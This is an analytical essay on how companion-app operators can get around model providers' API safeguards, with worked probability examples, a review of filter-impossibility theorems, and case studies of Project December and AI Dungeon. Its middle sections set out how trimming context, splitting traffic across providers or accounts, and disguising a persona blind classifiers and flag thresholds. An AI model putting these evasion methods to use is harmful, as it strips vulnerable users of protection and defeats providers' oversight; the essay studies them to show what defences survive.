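# How companion-app operators get around model providers' API safeguards, and which safeguards survive

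## How a companion app runs on another company's model

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Many of the companies that make these apps don't have their own language model. They pay another company to use one through an API, the interface their software uses to send text to the model and receive replies. The provider trains or hosts the model and sells access to it, the operator builds the app and writes the persona's instructions, and the end user talks to the companion.

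Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can partly control what the companion does. It can filter requests and replies, monitor accounts for misuse and cut off a customer's access. These controls are API-layer safeguards, which act on requests, replies or accounts and are separate from the model's training. Some operators have reasons to get around them, and how far they can do so depends on who handles the end user's words at each step.

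### One message, there and back

Suppose an end user who has talked to the same persona for three months writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow. The app sends her message to the operator's server, which puts together the context, meaning everything the model receives for one reply. The context contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, including the persona's name and character), some earlier messages, any stored memories about her and, at the end, her new message.

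The server does this for every request because the API normally keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the developer sends the full conversation history each time. The developer may write the earlier replies in that history instead of using Claude's. Anthropic has a test feature that stores conversations on its own side, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request and is gone within an hour of its last use. The operator therefore stores the chat history of a three-month relationship on its own machines.

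The conversation history may also have grown too long to send. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the history themselves, select the relevant parts for each call, and prune or summarise more aggressively when the total nears the model's limit. So if this end user told the companion two months ago about an earlier suicide attempt, tonight's context may not include that message. The operator's software decides what to include, and the provider has no copy of the full history to check the request against.

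The provider may check the request with classifiers, which are separate models that label text as acceptable or not. The main model then writes a reply, which may go through further checks before it returns to the operator's server. When Claude declines to answer, the response includes a refusal code and the relevant policy category, and Anthropic points developers to instructions for retrying on another model.

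The reply arrives at the operator's server as plain text, and the operator's software can show it, shorten it, replace it or throw it away. This kind of processing is ordinary, and one of Anthropic's own code examples trims and checks the model's answer before using it. But if the model gave this end user the number of a crisis line, the server could remove the number before the message reached her phone, and the provider's log would still contain the original reply.

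### What the provider sees

Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to detect breaches of its rules, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). It also collects account information, billing history, the length of each prompt and response, records of when a safety filter was triggered, and technical details that may include IP addresses. Google retains prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. If the app connects only to the operator's server, the IP address is presumably the server's, not the end user's.

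How much of this a person may review depends on the contract. Google Cloud keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but for some customers its terms give it no right to human review. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires operators to set up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the text, before they process the personal data of children under 13. This protects the child's privacy but leaves OpenAI with little to review if a conversation goes wrong.

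Google's list does not include the end user's age or the app's screen. The API carries text, which does not show how the operator advertises the companion or what the end user finally read, though a provider's staff could download the app and look. No provider receives what an operator sends to a competitor.

### The provider's controls

The usage policy is a set of contractual rules that an operator accepts by using the API. The other safeguards enforce those rules.

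OpenAI once screened developers strictly but has mostly stopped. The changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026) records an "App Review" in March 2022. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Some screening is returning with the version published on 21 October 2026 and effective 20 November, which requires intermediaries that give others direct access to OpenAI's models to get prior approval. That would cover routers, services that pass requests to many providers' models through one interface. An application does not need this approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features, as a typical companion app does. Google may review applications that run with less restrictive safety settings.

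Providers use classifiers to monitor API traffic continuously. Google scans it for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk and may hold back a reply while it runs further checks. If the check fails, no text appears. The same page says the current grounds for blocking an individual are risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which do not cover a despairing message to a companion. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes other classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, with particular attention to the sexual abuse of children.

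Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single request would not reveal. If a customer's project repeatedly looks suspicious, Google may have authorised staff review it.

End-user identifiers are meant to help a model provider trace suspected misuse to one person rather than to the operator as a whole. OpenAI asks operators to attach a stable label to each end user's requests, made by scrambling an email address or internal ID so that OpenAI does not learn who the person is. OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the operator's other customers. This control depends on the operator's cooperation. OpenAI recommends the label but does not require it, and the operator must send it again when using a different OpenAI API. OpenAI also relies on the operator to stop a blocked person from opening a new account. An intermediary between the operator and OpenAI can pass the label along.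 Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, the documentation of a company that runs a router, shows developers how to do this.

A provider's final sanction is to cut off access. When an organisation repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. Google may start with an email, then limit usage, temporarily suspend access and, for serious violations, close the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows sanctions ranging from a warning to throttling to termination. OpenAI also reserves the right to audit operators that serve minors.

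Trained behaviour is what the model tends to do because of its training, and it does not depend on filters, classifiers or an account team. The operator controls the system prompt and can use it to push against this behaviour. But the operator cannot remove the behaviour from a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, just by hiding information from the provider.

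### What the rules say about companions

The general usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google neither forbid nor mention companion apps. Their most relevant rules concern deception. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and bans products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour. OpenAI bans manipulating or deceiving people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. A persona that pleads with a lonely person not to log off might breach Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, but someone at the provider would have to notice it and decide whether it did.

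The companies have different rules on sexual content. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit material for everyone, including "erotic chats". Google prohibits content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors or exposes them to sexual material. Its usage policies contain no rule against consensual sexual text for adults, but the model may still decline to write it.

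Google has the strictest rules on minors. Its API terms prohibit any app that is directed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them, a standard that is hard to meet for a product with any teenage following. OpenAI and Anthropic let operators serve minors on conditions. OpenAI expects operators to take reasonable steps, which may include age-appropriate filters, monitoring that escalates high-risk conversations, and age checks where the law or the product calls for them. Its usage policies separately ban underage sexual or violent roleplay. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* holds operators responsible for safeguards on their own products and lists age verification and content moderation as possible measures. The provider does not normally learn users' ages, so it relies on operators to apply these rules.

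All three companies ban content that facilitates self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also ban content that promotes it, and Anthropic names glamorising suicide and giving instructions for hiding self-harm from others. These rules restrict what a chatbot may write, but the general policies do not tell the operator of an app for adults what to do when an end user says she wants to die. OpenAI's provision on escalation applies to services for minors. Obeying every rule therefore does not ensure that an operator protects her, since a companion could answer the message above with affection, stay in character and ignore what she had said, arguably without breaking any written prohibition.

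### The money in getting around them

The clearest commercial reason to get around these rules is demand for sexual content, which NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* describes as one of the main drivers of generative AI since 2022. OpenAI planned to meet some of that demand itself, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults from December. The company postponed the launch to early 2026, then shelved the plan indefinitely on 26 March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI confirmed this and said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar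 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode", The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports, and the company's age-prediction system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's underage users at 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let in some 12 million of them. Trained behaviour also seems hard to undo selectively, even for the company that trained the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to get reliable explicit text from models that OpenAI had built to avoid it. Training the models on data with sexual content also led them to produce scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

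The investors' objection is the most relevant to operators. Some investors asked why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web adds that smaller and less scrutinised companies already serve the market for AI-generated adult content. An upside too small to interest OpenAI could be the entire revenue of a small companion app, which also has far less reputation to lose. OpenAI shelved a feature of its own consumer product, which did not in itself change what API customers may do. The decision means the most prominent company in the industry is not meeting a known demand. That is evidence that operators have a motive to meet it, but it doesn't show that any of them has done anything wrong.

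Operators probably have motives besides sexual content for avoiding a provider's safeguards. Companion apps sell a consistent character, and a refusal in the provider's corporate voice spoils it, whatever the subject. An operator that depends on one provider also risks losing its whole product within days of a warning. Operators can have both motives without wanting to expose people to talk of self-harm. But the filters for sex and self-harm are on the same request path, so an operator that bypasses it to avoid one filter usually loses the other.

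### Four tactics, and where evasion begins

Rewriting context means changing, omitting or reframing material before it reaches the provider, so that a request looks more acceptable than the conversation it came from.

Splitting traffic means spreading one product's conversations over several providers or accounts. The requests are genuine, but no provider sees enough of them to recognise the pattern.

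Hiding instructions or identity means concealing what the product is or who runs it. Anthropic prohibits several ways of doing this: using another account after a ban, coordinating accounts to avoid detection, and accessing Claude through unauthorised resellers or services that misrepresent the product in use.

An operator that leaves a provider's API moves to an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it. The operator hosts the model itself, so no outside provider receives the conversation. It often fine-tunes the model first, training it further on chosen data to change how it behaves. Moving to such a model breaks no API rule because no API provider is involved. "Evasion" is therefore a slightly unfair word for it, but the end user still loses the API-layer safeguards.

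The first three are hard to tell from ordinary engineering by how they work. Google recommends pruning the history, Anthropic documents retries on a second model, and many businesses use several models to save money or survive an outage. Creating a persona is a normal use of a system prompt, and Anthropic does not require operators to tell end users which model is behind it. A workable test is whether the arrangement depends on the provider not knowing about it. An operator could tell the provider that it drops old messages to cut its bill and still keep its account, but not if it admitted dropping them because they would show that the person in an erotic roleplay is fifteen.

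The test leaves some awkward cases. For example, an operator might send sexual conversations to a provider that allows them and everything else to one that doesn't, with both providers' full knowledge. This arrangement complies with both providers' rules, but neither can see everything an unhappy user has said.

End users may try on their own to talk a companion past its filters. These attempts reach the provider under the operator's account, and without user identifiers the provider may be unable to tell whether the problem is one user or the whole app. Anthropic warns operators to expect end users to elicit prohibited material and holds operators responsible for safeguards against it. An operator that fails to stop these attempts has neglected that responsibility, but it has evaded the provider's controls only if it also helps users make the attempts or conceals them.

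## What each tactic hides from the provider, in theory

An operator that moves to its own model hides everything from its former provider. The other tactics leave the provider with some information, and we can work out roughly what it still sees with a little information theory and arithmetic.

### Rewriting the context

Take the end user who tells her companion that she does not want to wake up tomorrow. Her state of mind shapes the conversation on the operator's server. The operator's software turns that conversation into a request, and the provider's classifier turns the request into a verdict. A result called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain like this, in which each step works only from the one before. Once a step has lost information about the start of the chain, no later step can restore it. With S for her state, C for the full conversation, T for the text of the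 request and V for the verdict,

I(S; V) ≤ I(S; T) ≤ I(S; C).

I(S; T) is the mutual information between S and T, which measures how much reading the request reduces a reader's uncertainty about her state.

If the operator deletes every sign of despair before sending the request, a better classifier won't detect that despair. In the extreme case, the request is identical whether the user is desperate or bored, so the classifier must flag both kinds of user at the same rate. If it flags 1 percent of harmless requests, it will catch 1 percent of the people in danger.

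The inequality applies only to information that passes along the chain. If a provider kept last week's requests and receives a stable label for each end user, it has a second source of information about that user, which the operator would also have to cut off. The inequality also limits what an ideal reader could learn, and real classifiers fall short of that. An operator that reduces three months of chat to "has mentioned suicide twice" discards a great deal of information but probably makes a simple classifier's job easier.

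Hiding information from the provider also limits the reply, because the same inequality applies to it. The model works from the request, so its reply can't reflect anything about the user that the request lacks. If the operator removes the signs of her despair, the companion answers with a cheerful question about her day, which is a poor product for a company that sells closeness. To avoid that, the operator must either leave those signs in the request, where the provider can read them, or use its own model to make the reply reflect them.

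Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, prove a version of this trade-off for a more sympathetic case, a client who wants to keep private details from the company that runs the model. The client randomly alters the prompt before sending it, and the company tries to reconstruct the original words. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the private information leaked and the usefulness lost from the reply can't fall below a positive constant that depends on the problem, so the client cannot have both perfect secrecy and perfect replies.

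They also describe designs in which the client's own model combines the original text with the provider's reply to produce the final answer. A companion operator could do the same, at some cost. But a model that can recognise despair and answer it well can already do the hardest part of the companion's job, so the operator might have little reason to keep paying the provider.

The theorem concerns random changes to a whole prompt, which lose a little of all the information in it. An operator can instead choose what to drop, and dropping some facts has little effect on the replies. An affectionate reply reads much the same whether the user is fifteen or thirty, so deleting her age hardly changes the product. On most nights, neither does deleting the suicide attempt she mentioned two months ago. Rewriting therefore works best on background facts that a safeguard relies on but that small talk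 rarely involves. It works worst on the message she has just sent, unless the operator accepts a bad answer from the companion on the few nights when the answer matters most.

### Splitting one user's messages

In an invented example, an end user sends eight risky messages in a week. The provider's classifier flags each one independently with probability 0.6, and the provider steps in once the same person has three flags. If one provider receives all eight messages, it steps in with probability 0.95.

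Suppose the operator divides her messages between two providers, four each. Each provider has a 0.48 probability of reaching three flags, and the probability that at least one does is 0.72. If four providers receive two messages each, none can reach three flags, so none acts, even though the classifiers work as well as before. If the four providers pooled their flags, the probability would return to 0.95, but none of them receives what the operator sends to the others.

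If each provider instead acted on the first flag, at least one of the four in this example would almost certainly step in, but providers would also step in on many people who are fine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, someone who sends 200 harmless messages a week has an 87 percent chance of being flagged at least once and a 32 percent chance of triggering even the three-flag rule. A real provider probably couldn't apply either rule to heavy users of a companion app without a more accurate classifier or staff to read the flags.

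The example also assumes that the classifier catches or misses each message independently. A classifier that misses one of her messages may well miss the next for the same reason, say because she always jokes about it. Suppose each provider's classifier has a 60 percent chance of catching everything she writes and otherwise catches nothing. A single provider then steps in with probability 0.6, but the probability that at least one of two providers with unrelated classifiers steps in is 0.84. Splitting her messages between two providers would therefore protect her better, though splitting them among four would still defeat the rule.

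The example also assumes that each provider checks only the newest message. But an operator that wants a coherent companion resends the earlier messages with each request, including those another provider answered, so a provider that scans the whole request could find all eight. To get the full benefit of splitting, the operator also has to trim the history, which makes the companion forget earlier parts of the conversation.

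Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a filter can check whether each text is permissible, but has no access to related requests that someone makes in separate contexts. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore defines safety as a limit on the forbidden information a model is expected to reveal over a whole series of exchanges. A provider can enforce this limit only over the exchanges it receives.

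### Splitting a whole app's traffic

Detecting the operator is easier, because the provider can count flags across everyone who uses the app. In another invented example, an app sends 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5 percent break the provider's rules. The operator splits them evenly over four providers, so each receives 250,000 messages, including 1,250 violations. A classifier that detects 60 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of other messages would produce about 3,240 flags a day, compared with about 2,500 for a clean app sending that provider the same number of messages.

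Chance would make the clean app's count vary by about 50 flags from day to day (one standard deviation). The violating app gets about 740 more flags than the clean one, or some 15 standard deviations, so each of the four providers could notice it on the first day without talking to the others. The detection rates are illustrative guesses, and measured rates differ by classifier and subject, but an excess this large would be noticeable even with a much worse classifier.

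Splitting traffic across providers helps small apps more. At 1,000 messages a day and the same rates, a single provider would need about 10 days of traffic before the excess reached three standard deviations, while each of four providers would need about 41 days.

For a large app, though, splitting defeats the protection of a single user long before it hides the operator. Finding the operator doesn't protect the woman who wrote the eight messages, either. The provider learns that something is wrong with the app and may warn the company or eventually close its account, but the only effect she might notice is that her companion stops answering.

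The figure of 15 standard deviations assumes that all clean apps share the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, which is doubtful. A similar problem arises when statisticians compare hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard method that assumes every hospital has the same true death rate and attributes any differences to chance. This assumption often fails even after statisticians adjust for how ill the patients were, and the method then picks out too many hospitals as outliers. When Pavlou and colleagues applied it to heart procedures in England and Wales, the uncorrected version produced several more outliers than the versions that allowed for real differences, even though the hospitals didn't differ much. The false-alarm rates of a homework tutor and a tool for writing crime fiction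 probably differ a good deal more.

The table repeats the example, but lets the underlying false-alarm rates of clean apps vary around an average of 1 percent. The spread is the standard deviation of those rates, in percentage points. The last column assumes that the rates are normally distributed and that the provider has 10,000 clean customers of the same size.

| Spread between clean apps | Excess if one provider receives everything | Excess at each of four providers | Clean apps at least as far above average |
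|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 standard deviations | 15 standard deviations | None |
| 0.1 points | 2.9 | 2.9 | About 19 |
| 0.3 points | 1.0 | 1.0 | About 1,600 |

A provider could investigate 19 innocent customers, but 1,600 would be a serious burden. The two middle columns become nearly identical once clean apps vary at all. Splitting then does almost nothing to hide the operator, because the ordinary variety among the provider's other customers already hides it. Waiting for more messages doesn't help the provider much, because they reduce random variation but not the real differences between apps.

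The provider could widen its limits to allow for this variety, but then some bad apps will fall within them. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a Dutch study of intensive care units, similarly warns that mortality may still differ systematically among units within the widened limits, even though people commonly assume that any differences within those limits are due only to chance.

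Reading some of the flagged messages would help more than better statistics. About 23 percent of the violating app's flags are genuine, so a reviewer who read 50 at random would find around a dozen violations. In the clean app, the reviewer would find none, however many false flags the classifier raised. The provider would need the right to read the messages, which some contracts don't grant. It could also compare a companion app only with other companion apps, whose users presumably talk about love and misery at similar rates, but it would have to know which of its customers run companion apps.

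### Hiding the instructions or the company

The operator writes the system prompt, so it can present a companion as something else, such as a tool for drafting novels. This changes what the provider is likely to infer from the same user message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the people who tell a companion app they don't want to wake up tomorrow mean it, but only one in fifty who type the same sentence into a novel-writing tool do. A provider that steps in whenever the chance of real danger is above one in ten will act in the first case and not in the second, and both decisions are reasonable given the description. Leaving out the purpose has a milder effect, because the provider must then rely on how people use its models on average, and most of them aren't talking to a companion.

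The limit on what the operator can leave out is the same as for rewriting. The operator can conceal the persona's purpose, but the model works from the request, so something in the request has to make it answer as a devoted boyfriend called Daniel who remembers her sister's name.

Daniel also appears in the replies. A novel-writing tool wouldn't normally produce many thousands of short messages a day that call different people by pet names and ask how they slept. A provider that sampled these replies could probably tell that it was hosting a companion app, whatever the operator had written in the system prompt.

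A provider can apply some rules without knowing what the product is. Whether a reply is sexually explicit or explains how to hide self-harm from one's parents doesn't depend on the product. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether a reply is harmful. Their point is theoretical, and real classifiers still make mistakes on easy cases.

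Harm that depends on who receives the message is harder for the provider to detect. "Please don't go, I need you" is an ordinary line in a novel, but it may be manipulation when a companion app sends it to a lonely person who is trying to log off. A flirtatious message is against the rules if the user is fifteen. To recognize the harm in either case, the provider would need the facts that the operator has hidden.

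Hiding the company's identity mostly works by resetting the provider's count of flags against it. An operator with four accounts at one provider splits its traffic just as one with four providers does, and an operator that returns under a new name after a ban starts again with no flags. The provider has a better chance of catching this than it does when an operator uses several providers, since all the traffic reaches its own servers. It could link the accounts through payment details, internet addresses, or a companion character that appears in all of them.

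### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers prove that filters must fail in some circumstances. None is about companion apps, and how far the proofs apply here depends largely on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues study "semantic censorship", in which a provider permits or blocks text based on its meaning rather than on particular words. Their first result relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether it will behave in a specified way. Language models can write programs, so no filter can judge every possible output correctly. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem is also more relevant to malware than to companion-app conversations.

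Glukhov and colleagues' second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output on request, that the recipient may know how to reverse it, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when transformed. Any harmless-looking reply might then be a transformed forbidden one, so a filter that judges replies by their meaning has to permit everything or nothing. In 2023, they thought models might not follow instructions well enough to apply such transformations, though they expected tools to help models do so. It is presumably safer to assume that ability now.

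An ordinary end user, however, has no secret arrangement with the model and reads what appears on her phone in plain language. The operator could have such an arrangement, but would have to maintain it for every message it wanted to hide. The strict result also doesn't cover filters that consider the request and the reply together, and Glukhov and colleagues did not examine methods that look inside the model. They conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and use the usual remedies, including access controls and user monitoring.

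Ball and colleagues use cryptography to reach a different result. Their method relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing to open. If a filter has much less computing time than the model it guards, someone can construct a harmful request that the model can unpack but the filter cannot tell from an innocent one. The proof depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers generally accept but nobody has proved. It also shows only that some model can be attacked in this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior".

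The assumption that the filter is weak is realistic. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, point out that companies keep their filter models small because large ones would add delay and cost. The theorem also assumes that the filter sits outside the model and has no access to its parameters, which is less realistic for a provider that trained the model. Such a provider has the parameters, and can look at the model's internal activity or train it to refuse. The result is a bigger problem for an outside auditor, or for a cloud company that hosts another company's closed model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that a government auditor should have access to a model's internals.

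The paper's second theorem is about filters on replies, and it holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies to harm that neither the model nor the filter can assess directly. The paper's example is a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. A companion that makes someone a little more dependent every week is perhaps closer to that than to an explicit message, since no single reply looks harmful. This is only an analogy, because the proof concerns harm that someone has hidden with cryptography, while the companion's harm is hard to see because it builds up slowly.

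*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) adds experimental evidence that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own, so testing models one at a time is not enough.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) probably gives the most careful account of what such theorems leave open. It proves that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many possible texts. This sets no minimum error rate for the texts people really send, so a filter could still almost never make a mistake in use. When outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, a perfect filter exists in principle,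 though nobody may know how to build it or be able to afford it.

Amer and colleagues also consider rules that forbid a text because of what it leads a reader to do. Their proof assumes a reader who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, and they say it is not a theorem about persuasion. A depressed teenager doesn't read that way, so only experiments can show whether a filter can recognise messages that will hurt her.

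### Why a business might not bother

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of α × σ × λ on the expected loss from one use of a model. Here α is the chance that the use comes from an adversary, σ is the chance that the adversary then gets something forbidden past the filter, and λ is the least harm that this would do. An impossibility theorem doesn't supply any of these numbers. α depends largely on whether evasion is worthwhile, which for a companion operator depends partly on its budget.

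Research on computer crime has examined a similar gap between what attackers could do and what they do. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that it makes sense to demand protection against every possible attack in high-assurance settings, but not against people who attack for money, because they have costs and limited gains, and their methods must pay on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the same explanation for why most internet users go a year unharmed despite their many weaknesses. For example, an attacker who learns the name of one person's dog may get into that person's bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts are worth.

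Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, found support for a related prediction in records of two million attacks. If developing a new method takes a lot of up-front work, people who attack in bulk should stick to a few easy methods and be slow to adopt new ones.

These attackers are an imperfect comparison for companion operators, because they have to get through to many strangers, while an operator deals with one or a few providers every day. An operator can reuse an evasion method on every message it sends, so the work of developing a sophisticated one is more worthwhile for a large app than for a typical criminal. But if a provider catches an operator, the operator may lose the service its whole product runs on, whereas a criminal who fails just tries the next victim.

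A cost-conscious operator seems likely to choose the simple methods. It may already trim the history and keep a second provider for ordinary reasons. A misleading line in a system prompt is easy to write, though the operator may lose its account over it. An operator that finds all of this too risky can move the forbidden conversations to a more permissive provider. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, is a documented case of rerouting. None of these methods needs cryptography, and even an excellent filter could fail to stop them because the incriminating text would never reach it.

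## Operators that clashed with a provider

Three businesses built conversational products on OpenAI's models, clashed with OpenAI over what the models produced, and had other models to turn to. Only Project December is strictly a companion app; AI Dungeon is a text-adventure game, and Kumma is a teddy bear for children. The game and the bear belong here because their makers and OpenAI both discussed the disputes in public, and because a companion operator could do everything those makers did.

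### Project December, 2020 to 2021

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened Project December to the public in the summer of 2020. Its best-known character was Samantha, a chatbot that acted like a warm and curious friend. Users could also design their own characters by writing a short introduction and one sample line of speech. Rohrer offered two OpenAI models: GPT-2, which anyone could download, and GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted.

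He reached GPT-3 with a borrowed beta-testing credential. OpenAI had said it would carefully vet GPT-3's customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), but vetting a credential's owner doesn't screen someone who borrows it. The arrangement hid the operator and probably his purpose, but not the conversations, which still went through OpenAI's servers.

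Rohrer described the business in a 2021 interview for the podcast DevNews, which CodeNewbie republished. GPT-3 was so expensive that he passed the cost on to users. Five dollars bought 1,000 credits, and a character that cost 100 credits lasted about 100 replies on GPT-2 but only about 16 on GPT-3. OpenAI charged for the text he received and the text he sent, which included the chat history with every request. When a chat grew too long, his software cut the oldest part, so a character could forget the user's name after about ten minutes.

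In autumn 2020, a user called Joshua Barbeau created a character that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The San Francisco Chronicle published his story in July 2021, and Newshub soon covered it in New Zealand in *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021). Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the Chronicle article, OpenAI told him it was worried that people could train the chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021).

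The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* lists three conditions on which OpenAI offered to help Rohrer comply. He would have to stop users from creating their own characters, filter sensitive topics and install a tool that monitored conversations for toxic language. The first condition would have removed the feature Barbeau had used.

Rohrer refused, telling DevNews that recording and flagging people's chats would be a gross violation of their privacy. He told The Register, a technology news site, that talking to Samantha is "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person takes part.

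People tell a companion things they would tell nobody else, and some would stop if they thought a stranger might read them. But Rohrer's refusal didn't keep the conversations from OpenAI, which already received the text of every GPT-3 chat. It probably meant that nobody checked them for signs of danger, so a user who told Samantha she didn't want to wake up tomorrow would have had only Samantha's reply to help her. OpenAI had raised the case of a depressed user who asks the chatbot whether to kill himself and acts on the answer. Rohrer agreed that this was a horrible example, but he told The Register that the idea of these chatbots being dangerous "seems laughable".

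Rohrer said on DevNews that his work had been possible "only by virtue of flying under OpenAI's radar". That meets the earlier test for evasion, which is that the arrangement depends on the provider not knowing about it. But he made little effort to hide, since he wrote to OpenAI himself to ask for more capacity. OpenAI had been receiving Samantha's conversations for about a year by then, and it seems to have acted only after a newspaper story and a letter from him.

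On 1 September 2021, Rohrer posted an email from OpenAI that he called "Samantha's death sentence". Futurism reports that OpenAI began cutting off his access to GPT-3, which left Samantha running on weaker models, and that he eventually shut the chatbot down. The article doesn't name the weaker models, but they were probably GPT-2, GPT-J or both. Project December already offered GPT-2, and Rohrer had told DevNews before the cut-off that he had connected GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI.

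OpenAI's enforcement first left users with a duller companion that no outside provider monitored, and later with no Samantha at all. The Next Web (2021) argued that OpenAI was right because exaggeration about GPT-3's abilities had become dangerous and Samantha was adding to it. That may be so, but OpenAI's actions did nothing to help users who had grown attached to the chatbot.

Ten days after posting the email, Rohrer claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. Gadgets 360 (2021) quotes the post, but he wrote it in anger, and I would not put much weight on it without OpenAI's confirmation.

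 Such a search could link accounts that share a character, but it would also catch unrelated customers who happened to have one called Samantha.

### AI Dungeon, 2021 onward

*Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* notes that AI Dungeon was built on the same two models, but its operator started on much better terms with OpenAI. In the game, a player types what a character does and the model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019, had 100,000 players within the month, and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted the game in its marketing and, according to Wired, exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it imposed on most customers.

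A player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand of them and analysed a sample of 188,000. About 31 percent of the sample contained words that suggested sexually explicit content. Searching for words can't separate adult romance from abuse, but a share that high shows why OpenAI's standard filters would have been a commercial problem for Latitude.

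The two companies give different accounts of how the dispute began. OpenAI told Wired that in spring 2021 a new monitoring system revealed players typing words that made the game generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude says it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and was the one to approach OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude describes published stories and OpenAI's system could also check private ones.

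Latitude says OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit this material, a change Latitude agreed with, and let it choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's. OpenAI's filters also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

The filter worked badly. Players told Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. An automated system banned some people who had done nothing wrong, and Latitude's staff read players' private stories to stay within OpenAI's rules. Some players lost their accounts over passages that the model had written. Players discovered unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude says it later found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too.

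Any operator rushing to satisfy a provider could make the same mistakes. Latitude's filter had a legitimate aim, but players saw it as surveillance, and many threatened to leave or said they had cancelled their subscriptions. That gave Latitude a strong commercial reason to limit how much of the game OpenAI's rules affected.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's August 2021 announcement that, by agreement with OpenAI, a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would no longer stop the game but would go to Latitude's own models. Latitude said players would get slower replies, but fewer false alarms and more freedom in their stories. It ended its manual moderation the same month.

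OpenAI had agreed to the rerouting, so it wasn't evasion. OpenAI's filter still checked the player's request, but its model no longer had to write the reply. Latitude still banned sexual content involving minors, so the rerouting was meant for material that OpenAI rejected and Latitude allowed. After rerouting, only Latitude's safeguards applied to that material.

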